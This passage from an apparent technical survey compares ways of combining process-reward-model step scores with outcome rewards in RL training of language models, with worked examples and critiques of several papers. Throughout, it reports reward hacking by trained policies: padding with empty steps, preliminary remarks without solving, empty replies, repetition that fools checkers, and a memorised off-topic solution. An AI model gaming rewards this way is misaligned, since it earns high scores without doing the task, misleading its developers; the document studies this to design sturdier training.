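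Multiplying directly, as R × S, is worse. The less accurate policy earns 0.45 and the more accurate one 0.30. A right answer with a process score near zero earns hardly more reward than a wrong one.

*StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, combines the two forms. A correct answer earns 0.25 outright and up to 0.75 more for steps that match a reference solution, with small extra terms for format and consistency. Without these small terms, the reward is a quarter of R × (1 + 3S), which corresponds to a λ of 3. The paper points out that partial matches can't compensate for a wrong final answer. This is true of any single answer, but a policy that is right less often can still earn more on average if its step scores are higher. Under this formula, a policy that is right 50% of the time with a step score of 0.9 earns an average of 0.46, while one that is right 60%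 of the time with a step score of 0.5 earns 0.38.

If the process score is multiplied by correctness, a group with no right answers still gets all-zero rewards and provides no learning signal, which is the problem the process score was meant to prevent.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding a second score to the checker's reward with multiplying the two. The second score comes from a discriminator, a model that tries to tell the policy's outputs from human demonstrations, so it rates whole outputs rather than steps. The choice made little difference on bug fixing but a large one on a task called countdown code, where the policy could easily learn to cheat the checker and the discriminator could easily spot the cheating. A cheating solution still received the checker's reward when the scores were added, but its reward fell to zero when they were multiplied.

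That result supports multiplication when the outcome check is less reliable than the PRM. The result requires the plain product R × S, since R × (1 + λS) would still give a cheating solution with S = 0 a reward of 1. A developer who trusts the checker more than the PRM would want a right answer to keep most of its reward even when the PRM gives it a low score.

The same choice arises within a process score that has several parts. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) starts with a score for useful steps and multiplies it by a factor, 1 − λₖrₖ, for each of four kinds of undesirable step, where rₖ is the share of steps of that kind and λₖ is its weight. If 40% of the steps contain errors and the weight for errors is 0.5, the factor is 0.8. A weight below 1 keeps any one kind from reducing the whole score to zero. Another factor decreases slowly with length, and because it also multiplies the score for useful steps,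 a policy gains nothing by becoming concise if it drops the useful steps as well.

### Combining the scores of separate steps

So far S has been one number for the whole answer, but a PRM scores each step. Suppose one answer has four steps that each score 0.9 and another has ten steps that each score 0.6. For the rule based on changes, suppose also that the question scores 0.5 before any steps.

| Rule | Four steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.6 | How to raise the score without reasoning better |
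|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 6.0 | Add any step with a positive score |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.6 | Add easy steps that score above the average |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | Leave out steps that might score low |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.6 | End on a step that scores well |
| Sum of changes between successive scores | +0.4 | +0.1 | End on a step that scores well |

Only the sum gives the ten weaker steps a higher score. The sum also has no upper limit, so the process score can't be kept below the base reward. With λ = 0.2, the ten-step answer gains 1.2 from its steps, more than the 1 it would earn for being correct.

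The mean is safer than the sum but still rewards some padding. If the policy adds ten restatements of the question to the ten-step answer, and each scores 0.95, the sum rises from 6.0 to 15.5 and the mean from 0.6 to about 0.78. The minimum stays at 0.6, but the last score rises to 0.95 if the restatements come at the end.

The minimum instead rewards replies with few steps, because each further step can lower it but never raise it. A reply with a single safe step at 0.95 scores higher than the careful answer with four steps at 0.9. The mean and the last score also rank that reply higher, but later steps can raise them.

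The sum of changes equals the last score minus the starting score, so it ranks answers to the same question in the same order as the last score does. If the developer also sets the final score to zero, as potential-based shaping requires, both totals become −0.5 and the preference disappears.

The choice of rule depends partly on what the PRM estimates. If each score is the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, the last score is the most informed estimate, and summing the scores counts the same chance many times. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, the minimum is a reasonable summary, since one wrong step can ruin an argument. Multiplying the probabilities would be stricter, giving 0.66 for the four-step answer and 0.006 for the ten-step one, and it also favours short answers.

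### Repeated steps under summation

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that adding PRM scores to a reward for correct answers can fail badly. They used PPO to train a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 5, and each step added its PRM score with a weight of 1. The KL penalty was weighted by 0.1.

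Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems when it always chose the most probable next token. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.6%. With the process scores, accuracy instead fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data.

The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and later steps contained only a single word or an emoji. In one published example, sensible-looking steps such as "Understand pattern" scored above 0.9, while a step with the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The answer's return was 146.42, of which correctness could account for at most 5. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps add more to the return than a correct answer does, so giving correctness five times the weight of the process score did not prevent the padding.

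The labels help explain why the PRM gave useless steps such high scores. A second model completed each partial solution eight times, and Gao and colleagues labelled its last step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A pointless remark in a sound solution usually gets a positive label because the problem can still be solved after it. A doubtful step also gets one if the second model can recover from it. If each completion has a one-in-ten chance of success, there is about a 57% chance that at least one of the eight will succeed.

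Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, the steps that score 0.9 earn 0 and those that score 0.6 earn −0.1, so the four-step answer totals 0 and the ten-step answer −1. Padding can no longer raise the total, but every step that scores below 0.7 lowers it, so the process score favours answers with fewer steps that might score low. The reward for a correct answer therefore has to give the policy a reason to attempt difficult steps.

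Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the second-last step, which keeps its full score, and the last step, which gets nothing from the PRM because the correctness check already covers it. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the step rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Adding up the rewards from each step onward gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so every step except the last is weighted by its own score alone.

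Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, the reverse of potential-based shaping. The total over the whole answer equals the first step's score, so it can't exceed 1 however long the answer is. The policy can still raise the total by starting with an easy step, but only once per answer.

Training ended at 30.3% with Clip alone and 30.7% with Delta alone, about the same as with only the correctness reward. With both, it reached 31.4%. The remedies prevented a loss of almost 20 percentage points but improved on the correctness reward by less than one point.

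Gao and colleagues also tested the rules on artificial solutions padded with nonsense, repeated middle steps or repeated final sentences. A fixed penalty per step still gave high returns to solutions padded with nonsense or repeated middle steps. When the final sentence was repeated enough times, both this penalty and dividing by length gave the padded solution a higher return than the original. This is expected for the mean, which rises whenever the repeated sentence scores above the rest of the solution.

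### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that developers who use a PRM to choose among finished answers usually rank each answer by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well.

In PURE, the worst step's score becomes the return for that step and every step before it, since the earlier steps led to it, and later steps get a return of zero. To keep the ordinary training code, which adds rewards, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights summing to 1. If T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the weighted scores add up to almost exactly the minimum.

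A nine-step answer from the paper's training run illustrates the difference. The first three steps, which talk about the problem without solving it, scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The remaining six scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the scores gives the first three steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step a negative return. An update therefore makes the preliminary talk more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. With the weighted scores, every step has a negative return, and the fifth step, which is the first incorrect one, has the most negative.

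Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. They compared three rewards: process scores alone, checked answers alone, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, a random tenth of the problems had a checked answer, and the policy received only process scores on the rest.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum of process scores collapsed at step 25, both with process scores alone and with the mixture, in which a tenth of the answers were checked. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum process score remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached 49.3% with process scores alone and 53.3% with the mixture, compared with 48.3% for checked answers alone. On one benchmark, runs that used the PRM matched the accuracy of checked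 answers alone in about 30% as many steps.

The difference between sum and minimum is large enough to be convincing. The mixture's advantage is less certain. Of its five-point lead over checked answers alone, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which the mixture scored 82.5% and checked answers 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and checked answers 45.3%. However, the mixture also led on the two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

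These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. With process scores alone, the policy began to game the PRM at about step 270, when accuracy fell sharply while the process reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without checked answers. They had set the KL coefficient β to 0.001, so a difference of 0.01 in total reward between two responses changes their relative odds under the best policy by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. The KL penalty could therefore do little to stop the gaming.

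They describe three kinds of gaming:

- **Thinking without solving.** The policy writes preliminary remarks that score well and never attempts the solution. Summation encourages this, as in the nine-step example.
- **One enormous step.** The policy puts the whole answer into a single step. This happened when Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step reward at every step, which penalised answers for having more steps. They avoided it by subtracting a baseline at every token instead.
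- **No steps at all.** The policy replies "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writes nothing. The PRM reads from left to right and scores the text before knowing that nothing will follow, so it finds no mistake.

Empty replies are the extreme case of saying little, and using the minimum doesn't prevent them. Checked answers help because an empty reply always fails the check. The problems with checked answers aren't marked, so the policy can't solve only those and send empty replies to the rest. This is probably why having checked answers for one tenth of the problems was enough to keep training with the minimum stable.

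The trouble returned when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B, and training collapsed at step 365. They attribute the collapse to long, repetitive answers that the checker had accepted as correct. These first appeared at step 361, and the policy learned the pattern within five updates. Giving detected repetitions a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. Rewarding correct final answers therefore does not fully prevent the problem either, at least when the process score allows the repetition.

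*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses the first error instead of the worst step. If an answer is wrong, a PRM locates the first incorrect step, and the policy receives a reward at the end of the correct steps before it. A group with no correct answer can therefore still provide a training signal. The method requires less from the PRM than a score for every step, but it depends on the PRM locating the first error correctly.

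### Length and the sign of the scores

Summing step scores can reward stopping early instead of padding if the scores are shifted by a constant. Suppose the PRM outputs the same scores as before minus 1, so that a perfect step gets 0 and every other step gets a negative number. The four steps at 0.9 now add up to −0.4 and the ten steps at 0.6 to −4, while an empty answer gets 0, the highest possible total. The mean ranks the two non-empty answers in the same order before and after the shift, and their new means are −0.1 and −0.4.

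Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* that if GRPO adds up step signals from each point onward, the policy either pads its answers or cuts its exploration short, depending on the sign of the signal. They call this a "cumulative trap". Their method, PASS, uses a step called Divide-Length to replace the sum with an average per unit of length. PASS also standardises the process, outcome and format rewards separately, and gives the same credit to neighbouring parts of an answer that have similar values.

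Wang and colleagues tested PASS on mathematics, using a learned PRM, and on questions that require several facts, using a step signal that compares the policy's token probabilities with another model's. They report higher accuracy than the corresponding GRPO baseline in every setting. PASS changes three things at once, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from dividing by length. Dividing by length also doesn't fix the weakness that Gao and colleagues found with their padded solutions, because a policy can still raise its average score by repeating high-scoring text.

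Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, compared several rules for combining step scores within the same training setup. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with format, accuracy and process rewards weighted 1:4:3. Taking the maximum step score brought little improvement, which they attribute to a few unusually high scores. Answers grew steadily longer during training whether the process reward used the minimum, mean or maximum score.

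Responses could grow longer under the minimum, even though it favours short responses, because the accuracy reward was larger than the process reward and longer reasoning can help a model solve the problem. A policy can also write more within each step without adding another chance of a low score, because the minimum is taken over steps, not tokens.

Li and colleagues' own rule takes a weighted average of the step scores, with weights that depend on the scores and favour early steps, and divides it by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. It gave higher accuracy than the simple rules and shorter answers late in training. If every step has the same score, the weighting has no effect and only the division changes the reward. The four steps at 0.9 then get a reward of 0.47, while a single step at 0.9 gets 0.69. The division therefore favours fewer steps, which may explain some of the shortening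 that Li and colleagues credit to the weighting.

The choice of rule may matter less if none of the options lets raw scores accumulate. *ExpRL* (2026) used a language model to score partial solutions against a reference solution, then converted the scores into advantages for each segment in three ways. One used the gain from step to step, another compared scores with the final outcome, and the third centred them. All three produced broadly similar results on benchmarks not used in training.

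## What does centring scores within a group change?

Centring means subtracting a mean from a set of scores. Subtracting the mean of the whole group makes updates less noisy and leaves the objective unchanged, so the policy still learns to raise R + λS. Outcome-conditioned centring takes the mean over only the wrong answers, or only the right ones, which changes the objective.

### Why subtracting the group mean is safe

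Subtracting a reference level that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. The group mean does depend on that answer, because it includes the answer's own reward. The leave-one-out mean does not, because it averages only the rewards of the other answers in the group, which the policy samples independently. The algorithm REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses this mean.

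In practice, the choice hardly matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both show that the two centred rewards differ only by a constant factor:

**Rᵢ − mean of all G answers = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 answers)**

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one scores 0, and two answers in a group of eight are correct. The group mean is 0.25, so a correct answer's centred score is 0.75. The mean of the other seven answers is 1/7, and subtracting that instead would give 6/7. The centred score is 7/8 of this because the group mean includes the answer's own score. The average gradient therefore keeps its direction but shrinks by 1/8 in a group of eight, or by 1/64 in a group of 64. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

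A small example shows how centring reduces noise. Suppose a policy has one parameter and writes answer A or answer B with equal probability. Raising the parameter makes A more likely, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A PRM scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.7. Without centring, a sample of A contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45 to the update and a sample of B contributes 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The average contribution, +0.05, correctly favours A, but the standard deviation is 0.40, eight times the average.

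If the algorithm subtracts the true mean of 0.8, A contributes 0.1 × 0.5 and B contributes −0.1 × (−0.5). Both equal +0.05, so there is no noise. A real algorithm estimates the mean from the group, so some noise remains. With eight answers, centring on the group mean reduces the standard deviation of the update from about 0.14 to 0.008, while the average update falls only from 0.05 to 0.044. Centring helps process scores a lot because most of them lie well above zero.

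Whole-group centring does not stop a policy from gaming the process reward model. Centring R + λS gives the same result as centring R and λS separately and adding the results, so the trade-offs between accuracy and process score remain. If one of eight answers contains a stock phrase that raises its score by 0.5, the group mean rises by about 0.06 and the answer's centred score rises by about 0.44. Once all eight answers contain the phrase, centring cancels the bonus, but by then the policy has learned to write it.

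### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each group's centred rewards by that group's standard deviation, which gives more weight to prompts whose groups have a smaller one. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 in a group of eight with four correct answers and about 0.33 in a group of eight with seven. The division therefore multiplies the centred rewards by 2 in the first group and by about 3 in the second. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions.

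The bias changes the objective. If p is the chance of a correct answer and the group is very large, the average update on a prompt is ∇p divided by √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 × arcsin(√p) rather than of p. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Contested prompts still have larger advantages on average after division by the group's standard deviation, though their lead is smaller, so *What Broke & Why* exaggerates when it says that the formula "nearly whispers" about them. With the division, the average size of an advantage is 1 in the evenly split group of eight and 0.66 in the group with seven correct answers. Without it, the figures are 0.5 and 0.22. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the training update is exactly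 the group's standard deviation, which is largest when the answers split evenly. The two figures with the division are in the same proportion because each is twice its group's standard deviation.

The bias can also be small in practice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured it in runs with eight answers per prompt. Among groups that were not silent, the average multiplier was 2.84 for a set of hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of about 17%. Silent groups had a larger effect, as the hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run and the easy ones to 5.26.

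Process scores make the problem worse because they can differ by tiny amounts. If two answers have total rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, centring gives −0.005 and +0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.005 then gives −1 and +1, the same advantages that a wrong answer and a right one would get. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division keeps only the sign of the difference when a group has two answers. If seven answers have a reward of 0.50 and the eighth has 0.51, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65.

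A gap of 0.01 may be only random error in the PRM. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles the bound, all else equal. The risk is greatest in groups where all the outcomes are equal, because only the process scores differ there.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which centres the rewards but does not divide by the standard deviation. A gap of 0.01 then gives advantages of ±0.005. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length. Dividing by length gives a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens half the penalty per token of one with 1,000, so a policy can reduce this penalty by writing longer answers. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter,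 probably because it does not divide by length.

Other experiments show that dividing by the standard deviation can change what a policy learns, not just how fast it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the division. Without it, the model's scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully were 0.06 higher on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a reward with a bonus for diverse answers and calculated where training would settle. The division changed the probability of the best answer by up to 0.19, and 9-billion-parameter policies trained with groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

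### Normalising each reward separately

When a reward has several parts, a developer can normalise each part before adding them up. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose an answer can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. A group with totals of 0 and 2 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 1, although the better answer meets both requirements in the first group and only one in the second.

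Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), computes:

**A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁)/(standard deviation of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂)/(standard deviation of r₂)**

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the priority of each reward. GDPO then standardises the results over the whole batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. With equal weights, the better answer now gets twice as much advantage when it meets both requirements as when it meets only one.

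However, one of the paper's examples does not work. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give one, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero.

GDPO did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a task that required calls to external tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases. With GRPO, the figures were 30.2% and 76.3%. These are averages over five runs. When the standard deviation was removed from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never used the correct format.

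That failure shows that the division, although it amplifies noise, can also help a policy learn a small but reliable reward. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. If all the answers in a group have equal correctness scores, the division enlarges their differences in format to the same scale as the differences in other groups. Without it, those differences were probably too small to matter next to the differences in correctness on other prompts.

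On mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME, a competition benchmark, after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO roughly preserved its accuracy while GRPO lowered it. GDPO also cut the share of answers over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%.

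Separate normalisation did not stop the policy from learning the easier reward first. Under both methods, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. In a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. The same may happen with a process score that a policy can raise easily.

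*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used GDPO to train an image generator on two rewards, one for following the prompt and one for human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the score on the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both scores, by 10.5% and 3.5%. The paper notes that GDPO gives each reward the same scale by construction.

Normalising process scores within a group removes the size of the differences between them, which can be a drawback. Take four answers with outcomes of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and process scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The normalised process scores are +1.21, −0.73, +0.73 and −1.21. If the PRM had given 0.509, 0.505, 0.508 and 0.504, the normalised scores would be the same. In a plain weighted sum of outcome and process scores, differences that small would hardly matter in a group with both right and wrong answers.

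### One group centred in three ways

The choice of mean affects the process score. For the same four answers, the mean is 0.65 over the whole group, 0.6 over the wrong answers and 0.7 over the right ones.

| Answer | Outcome | Process score | Whole-group centring | Wrong-only centring | Right-only centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, strong steps | 1 | 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Right, plainer steps | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
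| Wrong, fluent steps | 0 | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, poor steps | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0 |

In wrong-only centring, the right answers keep their original scores. In right-only centring, the wrong answers get no process score at all.

Whole-group centring gives the fluent wrong answer a bonus of 0.15 and the plainer right answer a penalty of 0.15, so for these two answers the process score opposes the outcome. GRPO's outcome advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so with λ = 0.2 the plainer right answer still ends ahead, at +0.97 compared with −0.97 for the fluent wrong one. λ would have to exceed 6.7 to reverse their order.

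### Centring over the wrong answers

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose wrong-only centring to prevent fluent wrong answers from earning a large bonus. Their method, PROGRS, normalises the outcome rewards as GRPO does and then adds the centred process score:

- For a right answer, A = outcome advantage + λ × S.
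- For a wrong answer, A = outcome advantage + λ × (S − mean S of the wrong answers in the group).

The process score S comes from a PRM that estimates the chance of success after each step. PROGRS averages the estimates over windows of three steps and lowers a window's score if its estimates vary. For example, a window with estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 has a mean of 0.80 but gets a score of about 0.66. The whole answer's score is the average of its window scores.

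Rezaei Ravari and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that asks for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The policy assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its reasoning looked orderly and had a process score of 0.736. The wrong answers in the group had a mean process score of 0.643, so centring reduced the bonus to 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093, before multiplication by λ.

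They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the hardest problems in the MATH training set and averaged the test results over ten runs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, PROGRS with eight answers per prompt reached 74.9%. Without centring, it reached 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% that DAPO reached from outcomes alone with eight answers. DAPO reached 69.7% with 16 answers.

The penalty for varying estimates also contributed, since accuracy was 71.8% without it. These comparisons use equal numbers of sampled answers but not equal total computation, because they exclude the computation used to run the PRM.

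The most informative comparison uses four answers per prompt. PROGRS reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 63.8% for whole-group centring, and also led clearly on three of the other five benchmarks. Whole-group centring scored higher on AIME 2024 (13.3% against 10.7%) and slightly higher on AMC 2023 (50.8% against 50.3%), although the paper says that PROGRS had the highest accuracy on all six.

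With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS with eight answers scored higher than the stronger of two DAPO runs on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%), OlympiadBench (41.6% against 38.8%) and MinervaMath (37.5% against 36.0%). It scored lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%) and on both AIME sets. The paper's claim that PROGRS matches or exceeds DAPO across datasets is therefore too strong.

### Does wrong-only centring change the objective?

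Rezaei Ravari and colleagues call their centring an unbiased control variate, meaning a correction that reduces variance without changing the average update. They argue that the terms ∇ log π for the wrong answers add up to zero on average. This holds for all sampled answers taken together, but not for the wrong ones alone.

A short calculation, which the paper does not contain, shows why. Let p be the chance that the policy answers correctly. Since π × ∇ log π is the gradient of π, adding it up over every possible wrong answer gives the gradient of the total probability of being wrong:

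**sum over wrong answers of π(o | q) × ∇ log π(o | q) = ∇(1 − p) = −∇p**

The gradient of the success rate, ∇p, is zero only if no small change in the parameters would change the success rate. Subtracting a mean m from the wrong answers' scores adds −λm × (−∇p) = λm∇p to the average update, which is what an additional reward of λm for every correct answer would add.

The table shows the same result without calculus. Subtracting 0.6 from the two wrong answers is the same as adding 0.6 to the two right answers and then subtracting 0.6 from all four. The last subtraction has no effect on average, which leaves an extra reward of 0.6 for being right.

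The full effect of the process score depends on two averages. Let a be the mean process score of the policy's right answers and m the mean of its wrong ones. A policy can raise its average process score by being right more often (if a is above m), by writing right answers that score higher, or by writing wrong answers that score higher. The three kinds of centring reward these changes differently:

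| Centring | Extra reward for being right | Favours higher-scoring right answers | Favours higher-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-group | λ(a − m) | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong-only | λa | Yes | Yes |
| Right-only | 0 | Yes | No |

In the group of four, a is 0.7 and m is 0.6. With λ = 0.2, the extra reward for being right is 0.02 under whole-group centring, 0.14 under wrong-only centring and zero under right-only centring.

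This suggests a different reason for using PROGRS. If a PRM rates the wrong answers to a problem higher than the right ones, a − m is negative, and whole-group centring pushes the policy away from right answers. Under wrong-only centring, the extra reward for being right stays positive as long as the scores are positive. The correction λm is largest on prompts where the PRM overrates wrong answers most. So the bias helps keep the outcome dominant, as Rezaei Ravari and colleagues wanted, but it does this by changing the objective, not by lowering variance.

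The gap between 74.1% and 63.8% fits this explanation. Whole-group centring also removes the common level of the scores, so lower noise alone should have helped it too. The two methods treat a group identically when all its answers are wrong, because the two means are then equal, so any real difference must come from groups with at least one right answer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also report that centring the right answers as well as the wrong ones reduced performance in preliminary experiments. According to the calculation, that would remove all the extra reward for being right.

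But the comparison does not prove the explanation. The wrong answers had a mean process score of about 0.56, so the additional reward is about 0.56λ, and the paper does not state λ. In groups of four, GRPO's normalised outcome advantage already acts like a reward of about 1.6 to 1.7 for being right. With λ = 0.2, the additional 0.11 would increase this by only about 7%, which seems too little to explain ten percentage points. With λ = 1, the increase would be about a third.

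The whole-group run may also have gone wrong for another reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports 61.8% on the same benchmark for the same base model before reinforcement learning, without a prompt template. The test settings differ, but the comparison suggests the whole-group run learned very little. A run with whole-group centring and an explicit extra reward of λm for right answers would test the explanation directly.

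The paper's evidence for lower variance is weaker than it looks. Centring reduced the variance of the wrong answers' process scores by 75.9%, from about 0.081 to 0.020, but this doesn't measure the variance of gradients. Subtracting each group's mean always removes the differences between prompts, so the reduction mainly shows that the PRM scores wrong answers much higher on some prompts than on others. PROGRS also leaves the right answers uncentred. If all four answers in a group are right and score 0.9, each gets a bonus of 0.9λ, whereas centring the whole group would give each a bonus of zero.

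### A process-only run that collapsed

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, centre the process scores over the right answers instead. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) on process scores alone, and the result shows that whole-group centring gives little protection. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged each solution against a rubric and a reference solution, giving 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for one with fatal flaws. GRPO centred these scores within groups of eight and divided them by the standard deviation. Training used no KL penalty.

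Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 300.** Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0%.
- **Steps 300 to 600.** Answers became much longer, because the judge gave higher scores to answers that looked thorough. Accuracy stopped rising and began to fall.
- **Steps 600 to 700.** Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4%, while the training reward approached its maximum of 1.

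Tan and colleagues then examined the policy at step 1,000. One problem was to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three sampled answers, the policy began sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it and gave the result, 2. The correct answer is 1, which a policy trained on outcomes found in all three attempts.

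Tan and colleagues conclude that the policy had memorised a short, tidy solution that the judge rated highly, and used it when it got stuck. They examined only five problems, with three answers to each. On the easier problems, the policy did about as well as the other policies. But three independent answers are unlikely to end in the same irrelevant exercise by chance.

### Centring over the right answers

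PAPO adds two advantages that it normalises separately. The outcome advantage is the usual one from GRPO. The process advantage compares right answers only with each other:

**process advantage = (S − mean S of the right answers) / (standard deviation of S among the right answers)**

A wrong answer gets a process advantage of zero, however fluent it is. A right answer also gets zero if no other answer in its group is right. In the group of four, the right answers' process scores of 0.9 and 0.5 become advantages of +1 and −1. The total advantages are +2 for the right answer that scored 0.9, 0 for the one that scored 0.5, and −1 for each wrong answer.

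The process advantages of the right answers sum to zero, so they do not directly push the policy towards right or wrong answers. They can still affect accuracy indirectly, because a habit that raises the scores of right answers on one problem may help or hurt on another. A policy can also gain from padding its right answers if the judge gives padded answers higher scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the penalties severe. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, seven score 1 and one scores 0.5. The lower-scoring answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as GRPO gives a single wrong answer among seven right ones. A judge that wrongly sees a minor flaw can therefore train the policy to avoid a good solution. PAPO does not enlarge tiny differences, because its rubric has only three levels and unequal scores differ by at least 0.5. A PRM with a continuous score would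 allow tiny differences, and the division would enlarge them.

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, while training on outcomes alone peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. On the same benchmark, PAPO gained 3.3 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter model and 5.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. When Tan and colleagues added PAPO to DAPO on a fourth model, the gain was 6.1 points. PAPO also did better on the other five benchmarks, except that the smallest model lost 0.9 points on AIME 2025 and 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of science questions.

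PAPO's main benefit is that it can learn from groups in which every answer is right. With outcome rewards alone, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the policy improved. With PAPO it was about 44%, so about 80% more answers contributed to each update late in training.

On OlympiadBench problems that both policies solved, 39.7% of PAPO's answers also included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on outcomes. For example, both policies found that x = 9 solves log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2, but only the PAPO policy put 9 back into the equation. Such checks raise the judge's score, but they can also catch real errors.

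Two variants help to explain the gain on OlympiadBench:

| Method | How it uses the process score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Not at all | 46.3% |
| Product | Multiplies it by the outcome, then normalises once | 46.7% |
| Fullnorm | Normalises it separately over all answers, with wrong answers set to 0 | 49.6% |
| PAPO | Normalises it separately over right answers only | 51.3% |

Separate normalisation accounts for about three points and the restriction to right answers for less than two. Fullnorm differs from whole-group centring of real process scores because it gives every wrong answer a score of 0. In the group of four, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, and normalising them gives about +1.46, +0.40, −0.93 and −0.93. Most of the process signal then repeats the difference between right and wrong answers, which the outcome advantage already contains. PAPO's lead over Fullnorm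 is therefore weak evidence of how PAPO would compare with the whole-group centring that did so badly in the tests of PROGRS.

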